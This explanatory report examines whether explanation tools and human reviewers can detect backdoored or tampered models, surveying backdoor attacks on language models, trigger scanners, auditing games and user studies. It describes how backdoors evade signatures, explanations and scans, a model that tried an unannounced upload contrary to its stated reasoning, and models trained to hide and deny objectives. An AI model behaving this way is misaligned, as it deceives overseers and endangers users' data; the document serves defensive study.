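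Written reasoning has the same limit. A proof of inference that covers the whole reply would show that the approved weights generated the reasoning, but not that the answer depended on that reasoning.

### XSEC, a classifier built to explain itself

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the prediction. Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC for security data in which each file, website or network connection is a row of measurements. It works in five steps:

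1. *Select features.* During training, XSEC learns a set of masks, each of which picks out a few features. The masks stay the same for every input.
2. *Encode them.* A neural network turns each selection into a list of numbers.
3. *Compare with prototypes.* A *prototype* is a typical pattern that XSEC has learned for one class, such as malware. If *d* is the distance between the encoded selection and its prototype, the similarity is *s* = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)], where *ε* is a small constant. A close match gets a high score.
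4. *Predict.* The last layer calculates the class probabilities from the similarity scores alone.
5. *Explain.* XSEC takes the best matches for the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity: *w* = Σ *sᵢmᵢ*.

Suppose the two best matches for a suspicious PDF have similarities of 4 and 3. If both masks include the number of links but only the first includes the number of images, links get a score of 7 and images a score of 4.

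The explanation uses the same masks and similarities as the prediction, so it reflects the computation more closely than a LIME formula fitted afterwards. It still simplifies the computation by giving every feature in a mask the same credit, even if the encoder hardly uses some of them, and by leaving out the matches with other classes.

XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.33% on five data sets, compared with about 98.4% for a conventional image-style network. Shreekumar and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, but XSEC made roughly 1.7 times as many mistakes. It wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, compared with 3.1% for the conventional network.

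To measure stability, Shreekumar and colleagues ran each explanation method twice with different random seeds and compared the ten highest-scoring features. XSEC's two lists always matched, for a score of 1.0. LIME scored between 0.116 and 0.560. Its lowest score was on the PDF malware data, which has 135 features. Two lists chosen at random from those features would score about 0.07 on average.

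Stability is easy to achieve, however, and is little evidence of faithfulness. XSEC and six other methods scored 1.0 because they use no randomness when generating explanations. One of the six was Guided GradCAM, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the model's weights. LIME would also produce identical explanations on every run if the bank fixed its random seed.

XSEC consistently did better than LIME and SHAP on the deletion tests, which are stronger evidence for it than a comparison of individual cases. XSEC ranked the time-to-live feature among its top three for a malicious connection that all three methods explained, but LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network, which may have relied on that feature less.

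XSEC's explanations can help engineers find the cause of a mistake. In one data set, most harmless connections had a minimum time to live of 31, while malicious ones often had higher values. XSEC classified a harmless connection with a value of 254 as malicious, and its explanation listed that value among the main reasons.

The bank could train a model of this kind to score applications represented as rows of numbers, but it could not add the design to a language model it had downloaded or rented. An intruder who edits XSEC's weights can change both its explanations and its predictions, so the bank would still have to hash the weights.

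## Whether explanation tools reveal planted behaviour

The second premise of the case for dashboards is that tampering visibly changes some explanation the bank looks at. The hardest test of this premise is a backdoored model with a valid signature, because it passes every integrity check.

### Backdoors behind a valid signature

In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, running through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a model like this.

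Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted the BadEngram backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the built-in memory that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses to recall what it learned.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an even smaller change, a backdoor called Lazarus that involves fewer than ten of a model's artificial neurons. The backdoored agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, but a trigger such as a change of date could make it download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen any real attacker use the technique.

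A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. ProjectDiscovery could therefore have signed its own altered copy, and the signature would have correctly identified ProjectDiscovery as the signer.

### Two models that agree on every query

Many explanation tools, including LIME and the usual form of SHAP, examine a model only by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Let *f* be a clean model and *g* the same model with a backdoor, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* that lacks the trigger. Suppose the tool uses the same settings and random seed for both models.

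1. The tool chooses its first input, *x*₁, before it has any answers, so *x*₁ is the same for both models.
2. If *x*₁ lacks the trigger, both models give the same answer.
3. The tool chooses *x*₂ using only its settings and the first answer, so *x*₂ is also the same for both, and so on up to the last input.
4. The tool calculates the explanation from these inputs and answers, so the two explanations are identical.

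This holds however faithful the method is, because a faithful explanation of *f* on those inputs is also a faithful explanation of *g*.

A dashboard that uses only ordinary traffic cannot show a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that traffic. Suppose the bank's backdoored model approves anyone who claims to work for a firm called Harrow Pike. If no applicant names the firm for a year, that year's explanations will look exactly like those of a clean model. LIME's altered copies won't help unless one happens to contain the name.

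The attacker decides when the trigger appears, so the first application that could expose the backdoor is also the first attack. An explanation of that application might well give the employer's name a very high score, but this would help the bank only if it withheld the loan until someone had read the explanation and recognised the problem.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) notes that some sophisticated backdoors slightly bias the model's ordinary outputs away from the clean model's. To detect this bias, the bank would need outputs from a clean version for comparison, and a publisher that planted the backdoor would be unlikely to supply one.

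The argument does not apply to a tool that reads the weights or searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. Looking inside the model only while it handles ordinary applications may not be enough. If a network's inactive neurons output exactly zero, a neuron that stays inactive adds nothing to the answer or the gradient, so a gradient-based explanation would not reveal it.

### A trigger that is not a word

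Feature attributions can fail even after the trigger has appeared. In MetaBackdoor, a study by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, the trigger was the length of the input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model produced a fake email command containing the conversation so far. This happened in 75% of trials once a conversation exceeded 700 tokens. The three defences the researchers tried either failed or caught the attack by accident.

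An attribution divides credit among the parts of an input, but no single part is the length. Suppose an application has 20 equally long paragraphs, and a backdoored model approves it whenever at least 16 of them are present. Every paragraph plays the same role, so the Shapley values must be equal:

*φᵢ* = 1/20 = 0.05 for each paragraph.

If the software instead removes one paragraph at a time, 19 remain, the model still approves, and every paragraph scores zero. A loan officer would see either 20 small scores or 20 zeros. Someone who thought to test the model on inputs of different lengths would find this backdoor.

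Training the model further on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. It still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### Undetectable backdoors

Sending a much wider variety of queries may not help the bank find the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for any classifier, an attacker can construct a backdoored version that misbehaves only on inputs containing a valid digital signature under the attacker's own key. Finding an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ would, in effect, mean forging a signature. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm can do that by querying the model, except with negligible probability.

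Someone who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also considered an inspector who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Here they proved undetectability only for particular training methods. The main one is *random Fourier features*, in which a developer transforms the inputs with randomly drawn numbers and trains a simple classifier on the result. The attacker secretly draws those numbers from a different distribution. For every efficient test *D*,

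|P(*D* flags the backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honestly trained model)| is negligible.

This theorem assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

Childress and colleagues describe the edited weights in this work as "computationally indistinguishable from clean weights". This is true of the models in the theorem, but the theorem does not cover a language model trained in the usual way. The theorem also compares the backdoored model with what honest training produces in general, so a bank that had the original file for this particular model could still compare the two and find that they differed.

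### Saliency maps and planted flaws

Researchers can test an explanation tool fairly by planting a flaw themselves and seeing whether the tool finds it. SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino first described in 2018, was an early attempt to use explanations as a defence. It uses GradCAM to find the region of a picture that most influenced a classifier, then pastes that region onto other pictures. If many of them switch to the same class, the region is probably a trigger. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists SentiNet among the methods that need access to the model's internals.

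SentiNet pastes a suspicious region onto other pictures to test whether it controls the model's answer, so it doesn't rely on a person to recognise the region. But it needs a picture that contains the trigger, and the trigger has to occupy a small area, because SentiNet can't cut out a change spread thinly across the whole picture.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested a wider range of tools on an image classifier in which they had planted 12 backdoors with triggers that people could recognise. They tried 16 attribution and saliency methods, which often failed to identify the trigger even when given pictures that contained it. They also tried seven methods that generate new pictures to make the model give a particular answer. These methods can in principle reveal a trigger that is absent from the available data, but none was reliable enough to find every backdoor.

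### Auditing a classifier through its stated reasons

The best recent evidence for explanations as a detector concerns language models that sort text into categories and give a short reason for each decision. In August 2026 Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether a backdoor disturbs the connection between the reason and the input. Their method, Groundedness Drift, needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger. It gives each stated reason *r* for an input *x* a score:

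*D*(*x*) = 1 − max{*G*_words(*x*, *r*), *G*_similarity(*x*, *r*)}.

*G*_words is the share of the reason's meaningful words that also occur in the input. *G*_similarity compares the reason with each clause of the input, giving more weight to rare words. When *G*_similarity is lower than *G*_words, the score is 1 − *G*_words. Suppose this is the case in both of the following examples. If the loan model declines an application because of "missed rent payments and high existing debt", and five of the six meaningful words in that reason occur in the application, the score is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. If a trigger makes the model approve the same applicant for "strong credit history with substantial savings", and only "credit" occurs in the application, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

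The auditor calculates scores for 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each label, aiming to flag at most 5% of clean inputs. The method only needs the stated reasons to become unusual when the trigger changes the label, so they don't have to be faithful.

Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen, using four families of attack and five data sets. Before the audit, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. On the data sets of film reviews, questions and online comments, at most 1.9% of triggered inputs both got the attacker's label and passed the audit. For news articles, the share was about 1% with Mistral but ranged from 1.2% to 50.3% with Qwen. In each experiment, the audit wrongly flagged no more than 3.7% of clean inputs on average.

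In the same experiments, prompting the model for its reasoning and checking whether that reasoning supported the answer usually missed more than 90% of triggered inputs. A backdoored model can give reasons that support its wrong answer. Checking the reasons against the input worked much better, at least when the attacker had not prepared for the check.

Liu and Zou then trained backdoored Qwen models to produce reasons that sounded grounded in the news article. Groundedness Drift's AUROC, the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one, fell to between 0.365 and 0.565, which is close to or worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, the backdoor worked and went unflagged on between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs.

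An audit that uses more queries asks the model to quote its evidence, then queries it again on the quotations alone, on the article without them, and on separate parts of the article. It flags the input if the label changes unexpectedly. This reduced the share of successful attacks that went undetected to between 46% and 63% at the same false-alarm rate. Liu and Zou consider that share too high for an automatic filter, and describe explanations as "useful traces, not certificates". The audit also relies on the backdoored model itself to answer every follow-up query.

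At a thousand loan applications a day, a false-alarm rate of 3.7% would send about 37 harmless applications to human reviewers. If one application a day contained the trigger, the reviewers would usually find one real attack among 38 flagged applications. That workload may be manageable. However, the bank could not use the dashboard to inspect the model before deployment, because the method flags individual inputs and can detect the trigger only when an input contains it.

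### Auditing games

Other researchers have tested whether people and AI agents can find planted behaviour using several tools together. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which one group trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

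Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but those teams could also search the training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. A bank that downloads an open-weight model usually does not have its training data.

*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools more directly, using 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not make the agent more successful. Behaviours were harder for the agent to uncover in models trained more thoroughly to hide them.

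*AuditBench* supports using varied queries to find broad tendencies such as flattery, which usually show up across many conversations. An investigator has far fewer chances to observe a backdoor that responds to one company's name. A three-word trigger from a 50,000-word vocabulary has 125 trillion possibilities, and testing a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years. Searching for such a trigger therefore requires some sign that one guess is closer than another.

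### Searching for the trigger

Popovic and colleagues designed their scanner, DeBackdoor, to provide that guidance for image classifiers. It needs the probability a model gives each class, a small set of clean pictures, and a general description of the kind of trigger to look for, such as a patch or a faint pattern. It starts with a random trigger, makes a small change and tests whether the new trigger works better.

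Simply counting how often the model changes its answer would give too little guidance, because most small improvements don't change any answers. DeBackdoor instead calculates, for each picture, the difference *δ* between the probability of the target class and the highest probability of any other class. Its search score is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−*λδ*)),

where *λ* controls how sharply the score changes around *δ* = 0. Suppose a candidate trigger gives "approve" a probability of 0.45 and "decline" 0.55. With *λ* at 10, the score is about 0.27. If a small change to the trigger raises "approve" to 0.49, the model still declines but the score rises to about 0.45, so the search keeps the change. The scanner sometimes also accepts a worse trigger, which helps it avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as the search goes on.

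DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones in a public data set of 2,000 models, except when the models recognised handwritten digits and the trigger was a patch. In that case, its AUROC was 0.9. The patch could cover up to 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 picture, enough to redraw part of a digit, and many false alarms involved triggers that made other digits look like an 8.

A search for triggers could raise the same kind of false alarm with a loan model. It might find that adding "annual income: $900,000" makes the model approve almost everyone. The phrase works as a trigger, although the model may have no backdoor. Someone at the bank would have to decide whether each trigger was a legitimate reason for the decision.

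The right alarm threshold also depends on the attack. Popovic and colleagues use 95% as their standard threshold. The average search score for models with WaNet, a subtle type of backdoor, was always above 95%, but for models with LIRA, another subtle type, it was as low as 59%. Clean models scored much lower than backdoored ones in both cases, but a bank that used the 95% threshold for all models would miss many with the LIRA backdoor.

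### Scanners for language models

A language model has far more possible outputs than a classifier, so scanning for every trigger and target is harder. BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Training a backdoor tends to make each word of that output strongly predict the next, so BAIT can start from a possible first word and check whether the model continues with suspiciously high certainty. It needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. It outperformed five other methods on 153 language models. BAIT would find little evidence in a loan model whose planted output is the single word "approve", because it relies on the connection between successive words.

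Microsoft released a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner first extracts text that the model has memorised, since backdoored models tend to leak examples from their poisoned training data. It then isolates suspicious phrases and looks for three signs that one of them is a trigger:

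- The model's attention concentrates on the phrase in isolation, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model reproduces the phrase when the scanner extracts memorised text.
- Partial or approximate versions of the phrase also activate the behaviour.

The scanner produces a ranked list of candidate triggers. It needs the model files, so a bank that rents a closed model cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and would probably have more trouble with a model that only tended to favour one broker's clients. It would presumably also miss MetaBackdoor, which has no phrase to extract.

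Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that harmless failures in development can also produce backdoor-like behaviour. Finding a trigger would therefore not prove that someone planted it.

| Method | Access needed | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | Queries that return a label and a reason, plus 256 clean examples | All but 1.9% or less of triggered inputs on four data sets; up to 50.3% passed on news | At most 3.7% of clean inputs |
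| Groundedness Drift, when the attacker also fakes the reasons | The same | Between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs passed | Threshold set to flag 10% of clean inputs |
| DeBackdoor | Class probabilities, some clean pictures and a description of possible triggers | Perfect separation in most tests; AUROC of 0.9 for patches on digits | Mostly classes that are easy to imitate |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | Backdoors with fixed outputs, most reliably | "Low", according to Microsoft |

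These figures measure different things because Groundedness Drift checks one input at a time, while DeBackdoor and Microsoft's scanner check a whole model before anyone uses it.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of the models a bank considers contain a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alarm raises the probability of a backdoor to about 15%, and a clean scan lowers it to about 0.1%. But if the attacker has designed the backdoor to avoid the scanner, so that the detection rate is only 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, a clean scan leaves the probability at 1%.

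BadBone, an attack on image models, plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. In one test described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, no more often than on a clean model. On standard tests of adapted models, it worked close to 99% of the time. Six published defences passed most of the poisoned models as clean, and two passed all of them. A bank that adapts a downloaded model should therefore scan the adapted version too, though the defences might still miss the backdoor.

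Some backdoors are built into a model's architecture, the structure that determines how it uses its weights. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. In a user study by the same researchers, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious component added to a model's architecture.

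Guardian, a scanner from Protect AI, can look for this kind of structure at scale. It scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of various kinds across 51,700 models. Childress and colleagues found no public analysis showing that any of the suspected architectural backdoors could be activated, so they treat the warnings as suspicions.

The strongest check is to compare a model's weights with the originals. Microsoft recommends comparing every new version with its stated base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while a backdoor like Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

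Suppose a model has a million such groups, each of length 1, and fine-tuning changes each by 0.01. The overall distance between the two versions is √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10. If an attacker also changes ten groups by 2 each, the distance rises only to about 12, which could look like slightly heavier fine-tuning. Listing the groups separately would make the ten stand out, because each has changed 200 times as much as the others.

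Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could also spot unusual changes when asked to examine the weights, but needed the original model to do so reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". If the publisher put the backdoor in the original, comparing the model with the original won't reveal it. The bank can then only search for the trigger and gather what evidence it can about how the publisher trained the model.

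### An upload that a sandbox blocked

A suspicious action can be hard to interpret even after someone has caught it. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an incident that the AI company Cohere reported in October 2026. Someone had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model, blocked the connection.

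A monitor that compared the model's stated reasoning with its action, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends, would have raised an alarm, but nobody has established that the model contained a backdoor. Check Point replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes reports that the destinations varied, which seems more like confusion than a planted instruction to send data to one place, although an attacker could also vary the address.

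The number of replays limits what they can rule out. A behaviour that occurs in 4.6% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 64 replays. A behaviour that depends on a trigger absent from the replayed conversation might not appear even in a million replays.

The sandbox worked without anyone needing to settle the question. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting outbound connections and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. A loan model that only answers "approve" or "decline" doesn't upload anything that a sandbox could block, but the bank could get similar protection by applying fixed lending limits outside the model and requiring staff to approve any loan above a certain amount.

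## Whether people who read explanations notice a faulty model

The third premise of the case for dashboards is that a loan officer will notice when an explanation shows something wrong, such as a high score for a broker's name. Researchers have tested similar situations by giving people faulty models with explanations and recording how they respond. Studies that only ask whether people trust a model or like an explanation provide much weaker evidence, because people can say one thing and do another.

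### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a data set, a model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. Each model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves explain the prediction. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

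The exercise contained six problems that data scientists often face. For one, Kaur and colleagues changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The charts showed the resulting jump in the model's predictions at 38. Although one question asked directly about age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt. Another participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

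Three people noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Participants did better on problems that depended more on general knowledge than on close reading of a chart. For example, ten participants questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today.

Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the exercise without a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered them.

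Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw correct charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable deployment rating. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with a nonsensical explanation.

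The survey matches the bank's situation fairly closely. A reviewer who feels uneasy about an explanation but approves the model anyway gives the bank no protection. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several studies as evidence that people misuse and over-trust such tools.

### A model with nothing hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself, a short formula for the price of a New York apartment. This avoided confusing charts and unfaithful explanations, which might have caused the results above. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and published their hypotheses in advance.

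In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments had sold for. Some saw only a model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. A comparison group had no model.

Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula didn't adjust for this unusual ratio, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who saw only the prediction. For another unusual apartment, which had a real sale price, people without a model made the most accurate estimates and people who saw the formula made the least accurate.

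For ordinary apartments, people who had the model still did better than the comparison group. Seeing a two-feature formula also made it easier to guess what the model would predict. It made people slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, which measuring confidence alone would not have shown.

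The second experiment repeated the first with lower prices and found the same harm from showing the formula. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

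The participants were members of the public working with a simple model whose error was unintentional, so the size of the effect may not carry over to loan officers. The two remedies would be inexpensive for a bank to try, and neither requires an explanation of the model. An officer could record a provisional decision before seeing the model's answer, and software could flag applications with unusual combinations of facts.

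### Faults the reader doesn't know to look for

After an intrusion, the bank won't know which feature to watch. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a *spurious signal*, a mark that predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a model that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray might rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

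For the experiment on people, 200 participants judged models that recognised dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three types of explanation or, in the comparison condition, only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad produces a saliency map.
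- TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped".
- Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
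|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty model. Each type did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But people who saw influence functions also gave the sound model a 3, so they had only become more cautious in general. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model.

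TCAV tests only the concepts that the user supplies, so it helps only if the user already suspects the right thing. At the bank, a user could check whether the broker's name affects approvals, but couldn't use TCAV to find out whether anything at all is wrong with the model.

In a separate test without participants, saliency maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it. A careful reader of such a map would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

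*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals, and it proposes a way to score explanation methods on this task. A high score would support the second premise by showing that the evidence is present in the explanation, although someone would still have to notice it.

### What security analysts say and what they do

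Security analysts might do better, since their job is to look for attacks. In *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 about tools that use machine learning to detect threats. The researchers described four types of explanation. Sixteen participants thought seeing similar past cases would help, and 15 thought a list of the most important features would. Ten said they would use explanations to check whether a model was correct.

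Some practitioners were also worried, including one who feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Only four considered resistance to attack important when choosing a tool, and false alarms were a much more common complaint. Mink and colleagues did not measure anyone's accuracy, so the interviews show what practitioners expect from explanations, not whether explanations work.

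Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, put the worry about misleading explanations to the test. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible *phishing*, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money. The trial divided 167 professional analysts at random into three groups, and each analyst classified 25 emails:

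- The control group saw the emails in random order and had no help from the agent.
- A second group saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and short written reasons. These analysts also knew roughly how often the agent was right.
- A third group saw the emails in that order too, but knew nothing about the agent.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. In each queue, one malicious email carried a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible reason borrowed from a harmless email. Analysts who saw the verdict and reason missed this email 46% of the time, while analysts in the control group missed the same kind of email 17% of the time.

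This is the most relevant result for the bank, because an attacker who alters a loan model wants it to approve bad applications for reasons that look ordinary. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison uses little more than 50 decisions per group. The verdict and the reason also appeared together, and the verdict alone might have misled people just as much. Analysts had heard that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, so they had some reason to rely on them.

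The agent's false alarms did no measurable harm. When it wrongly called an email malicious, analysts using the agent accepted the mistake 54% of the time, and the control group made the same mistake 48% of the time, a difference well within chance. The analysts using the agent also spent more time on malicious emails, which supports Bono's claim that they didn't simply approve its warnings.

Analysts who reviewed only the emails that the agent marked as malicious would find 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as the control group. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it falls to about three times under the trial's most pessimistic assumptions. Most of the gain came from removing harmless emails from the queue. Verdicts and explanations together accounted for 13–22% of it.

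Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with it. Skipping this review saves a lot of time, but analysts with the agent's help still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, and they would catch none without reviewing them. A bank worried about tampering should keep sending a random sample of approvals to staff who can't see the model's verdict or its reasons.

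### Comparing four ways to explain an alert

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated security alerts with advice from an AI system. Each participant classified four alerts with each of four types of explanation. The counterfactual explanations sometimes had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid explanations showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written reason beneath it.

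| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 |

Accuracy and trust rose together, so the design of an explanation matters. But every participant had an explanation, and Rajhans does not report how often the AI's advice was wrong, so the figures can't show whether people caught its mistakes or just followed good advice more often. Rajhans calls the last measure "trust calibration", but it comes from a trust questionnaire. Well-calibrated users would trust good advice more than bad advice, and an average trust score can't show whether they did.

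Inexperienced participants tended to accept written reasons uncritically. Written reasons are also the easiest type of explanation to add to a language model, and participants read them the fastest. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, treats the study's recommendations as preliminary because only 24 people took part.

### When explanations helped

The clearest common feature of the more encouraging results is that people knew what kind of fault to look for. A warning about spurious signals made TCAV useful, and a warning about odd apartments removed the harm done by showing people the formula. The specialist teams in Anthropic's auditing game also knew to look for a hidden objective. A bank could give its reviewers a short list of questions, such as whether a broker's name, an employer or the length of an application affects the decision, but an attacker who guessed the list could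 choose a factor that isn't on it.

Training also seems to help, though there is less evidence for this. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a tool based on *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly a fact supports one conclusion over another. Most used it successfully to answer questions about a model, despite struggling with background ideas such as the probability of each class before seeing any evidence. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. But Kaur and colleagues' participants also had tutorials, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, so a printed handout is probably not enough.

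Explanations should also help more when checking them takes less effort than working out the answer. Rajhans's counterfactuals could partly be checked this way, since a user could move a slider and see whether the advice changed as expected. Suppose a loan officer needs 30 minutes to assess an application from scratch. If the model declines it because of "missed rent in March and April, page 4", the officer can check page 4 in a minute. If the dashboard shows only that income contributed 0.30 to the score, the officer can't check that figure against the application and has to either do the full assessment or trust the number.

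A reader who checks page 4 still can't tell whether the reason given reflects how the model made its decision, or whether the model left out strong evidence in the applicant's favour.

### Ten altered models among ten thousand

Even a very good reviewer would raise mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 deployed model versions and someone has altered 10 of them. A reviewer who reads the explanations for every version and flags 90% of the altered ones and 5% of the sound ones would flag nine altered versions and about 500 sound ones. The 90% and 5% rates are invented and probably generous, given that four of 11 data scientists questioned the jump at age 38.

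The reviewer correctly flags 9 altered versions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. The probability that a flagged version is really altered is

9 / (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%.

If each investigation takes two hours, the company will spend about 1,000 hours to find nine altered models and will still miss one. Staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 sound versions.

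If two reviewers have to agree before flagging a version and their mistakes are independent, they will flag about 8 altered versions and 25 sound ones, so roughly a quarter of the alarms will be real. But a second reviewer helps less than this calculation suggests, because both read the same explanations and a misleading chart would probably mislead both.

Now suppose the company compares the hash of each version's files with the one it recorded at approval. If the intruder changed those files, all 10 altered versions fail the check. A sound version rarely fails unless staff made an authorised change and nobody recorded the new hash. If that has happened to 20 versions, the company gets 30 alarms, and a third of them are real. The false alarms are also easier to resolve, because someone can look for the person who made the change, and they reveal gaps in the records that the company ought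 to fix.

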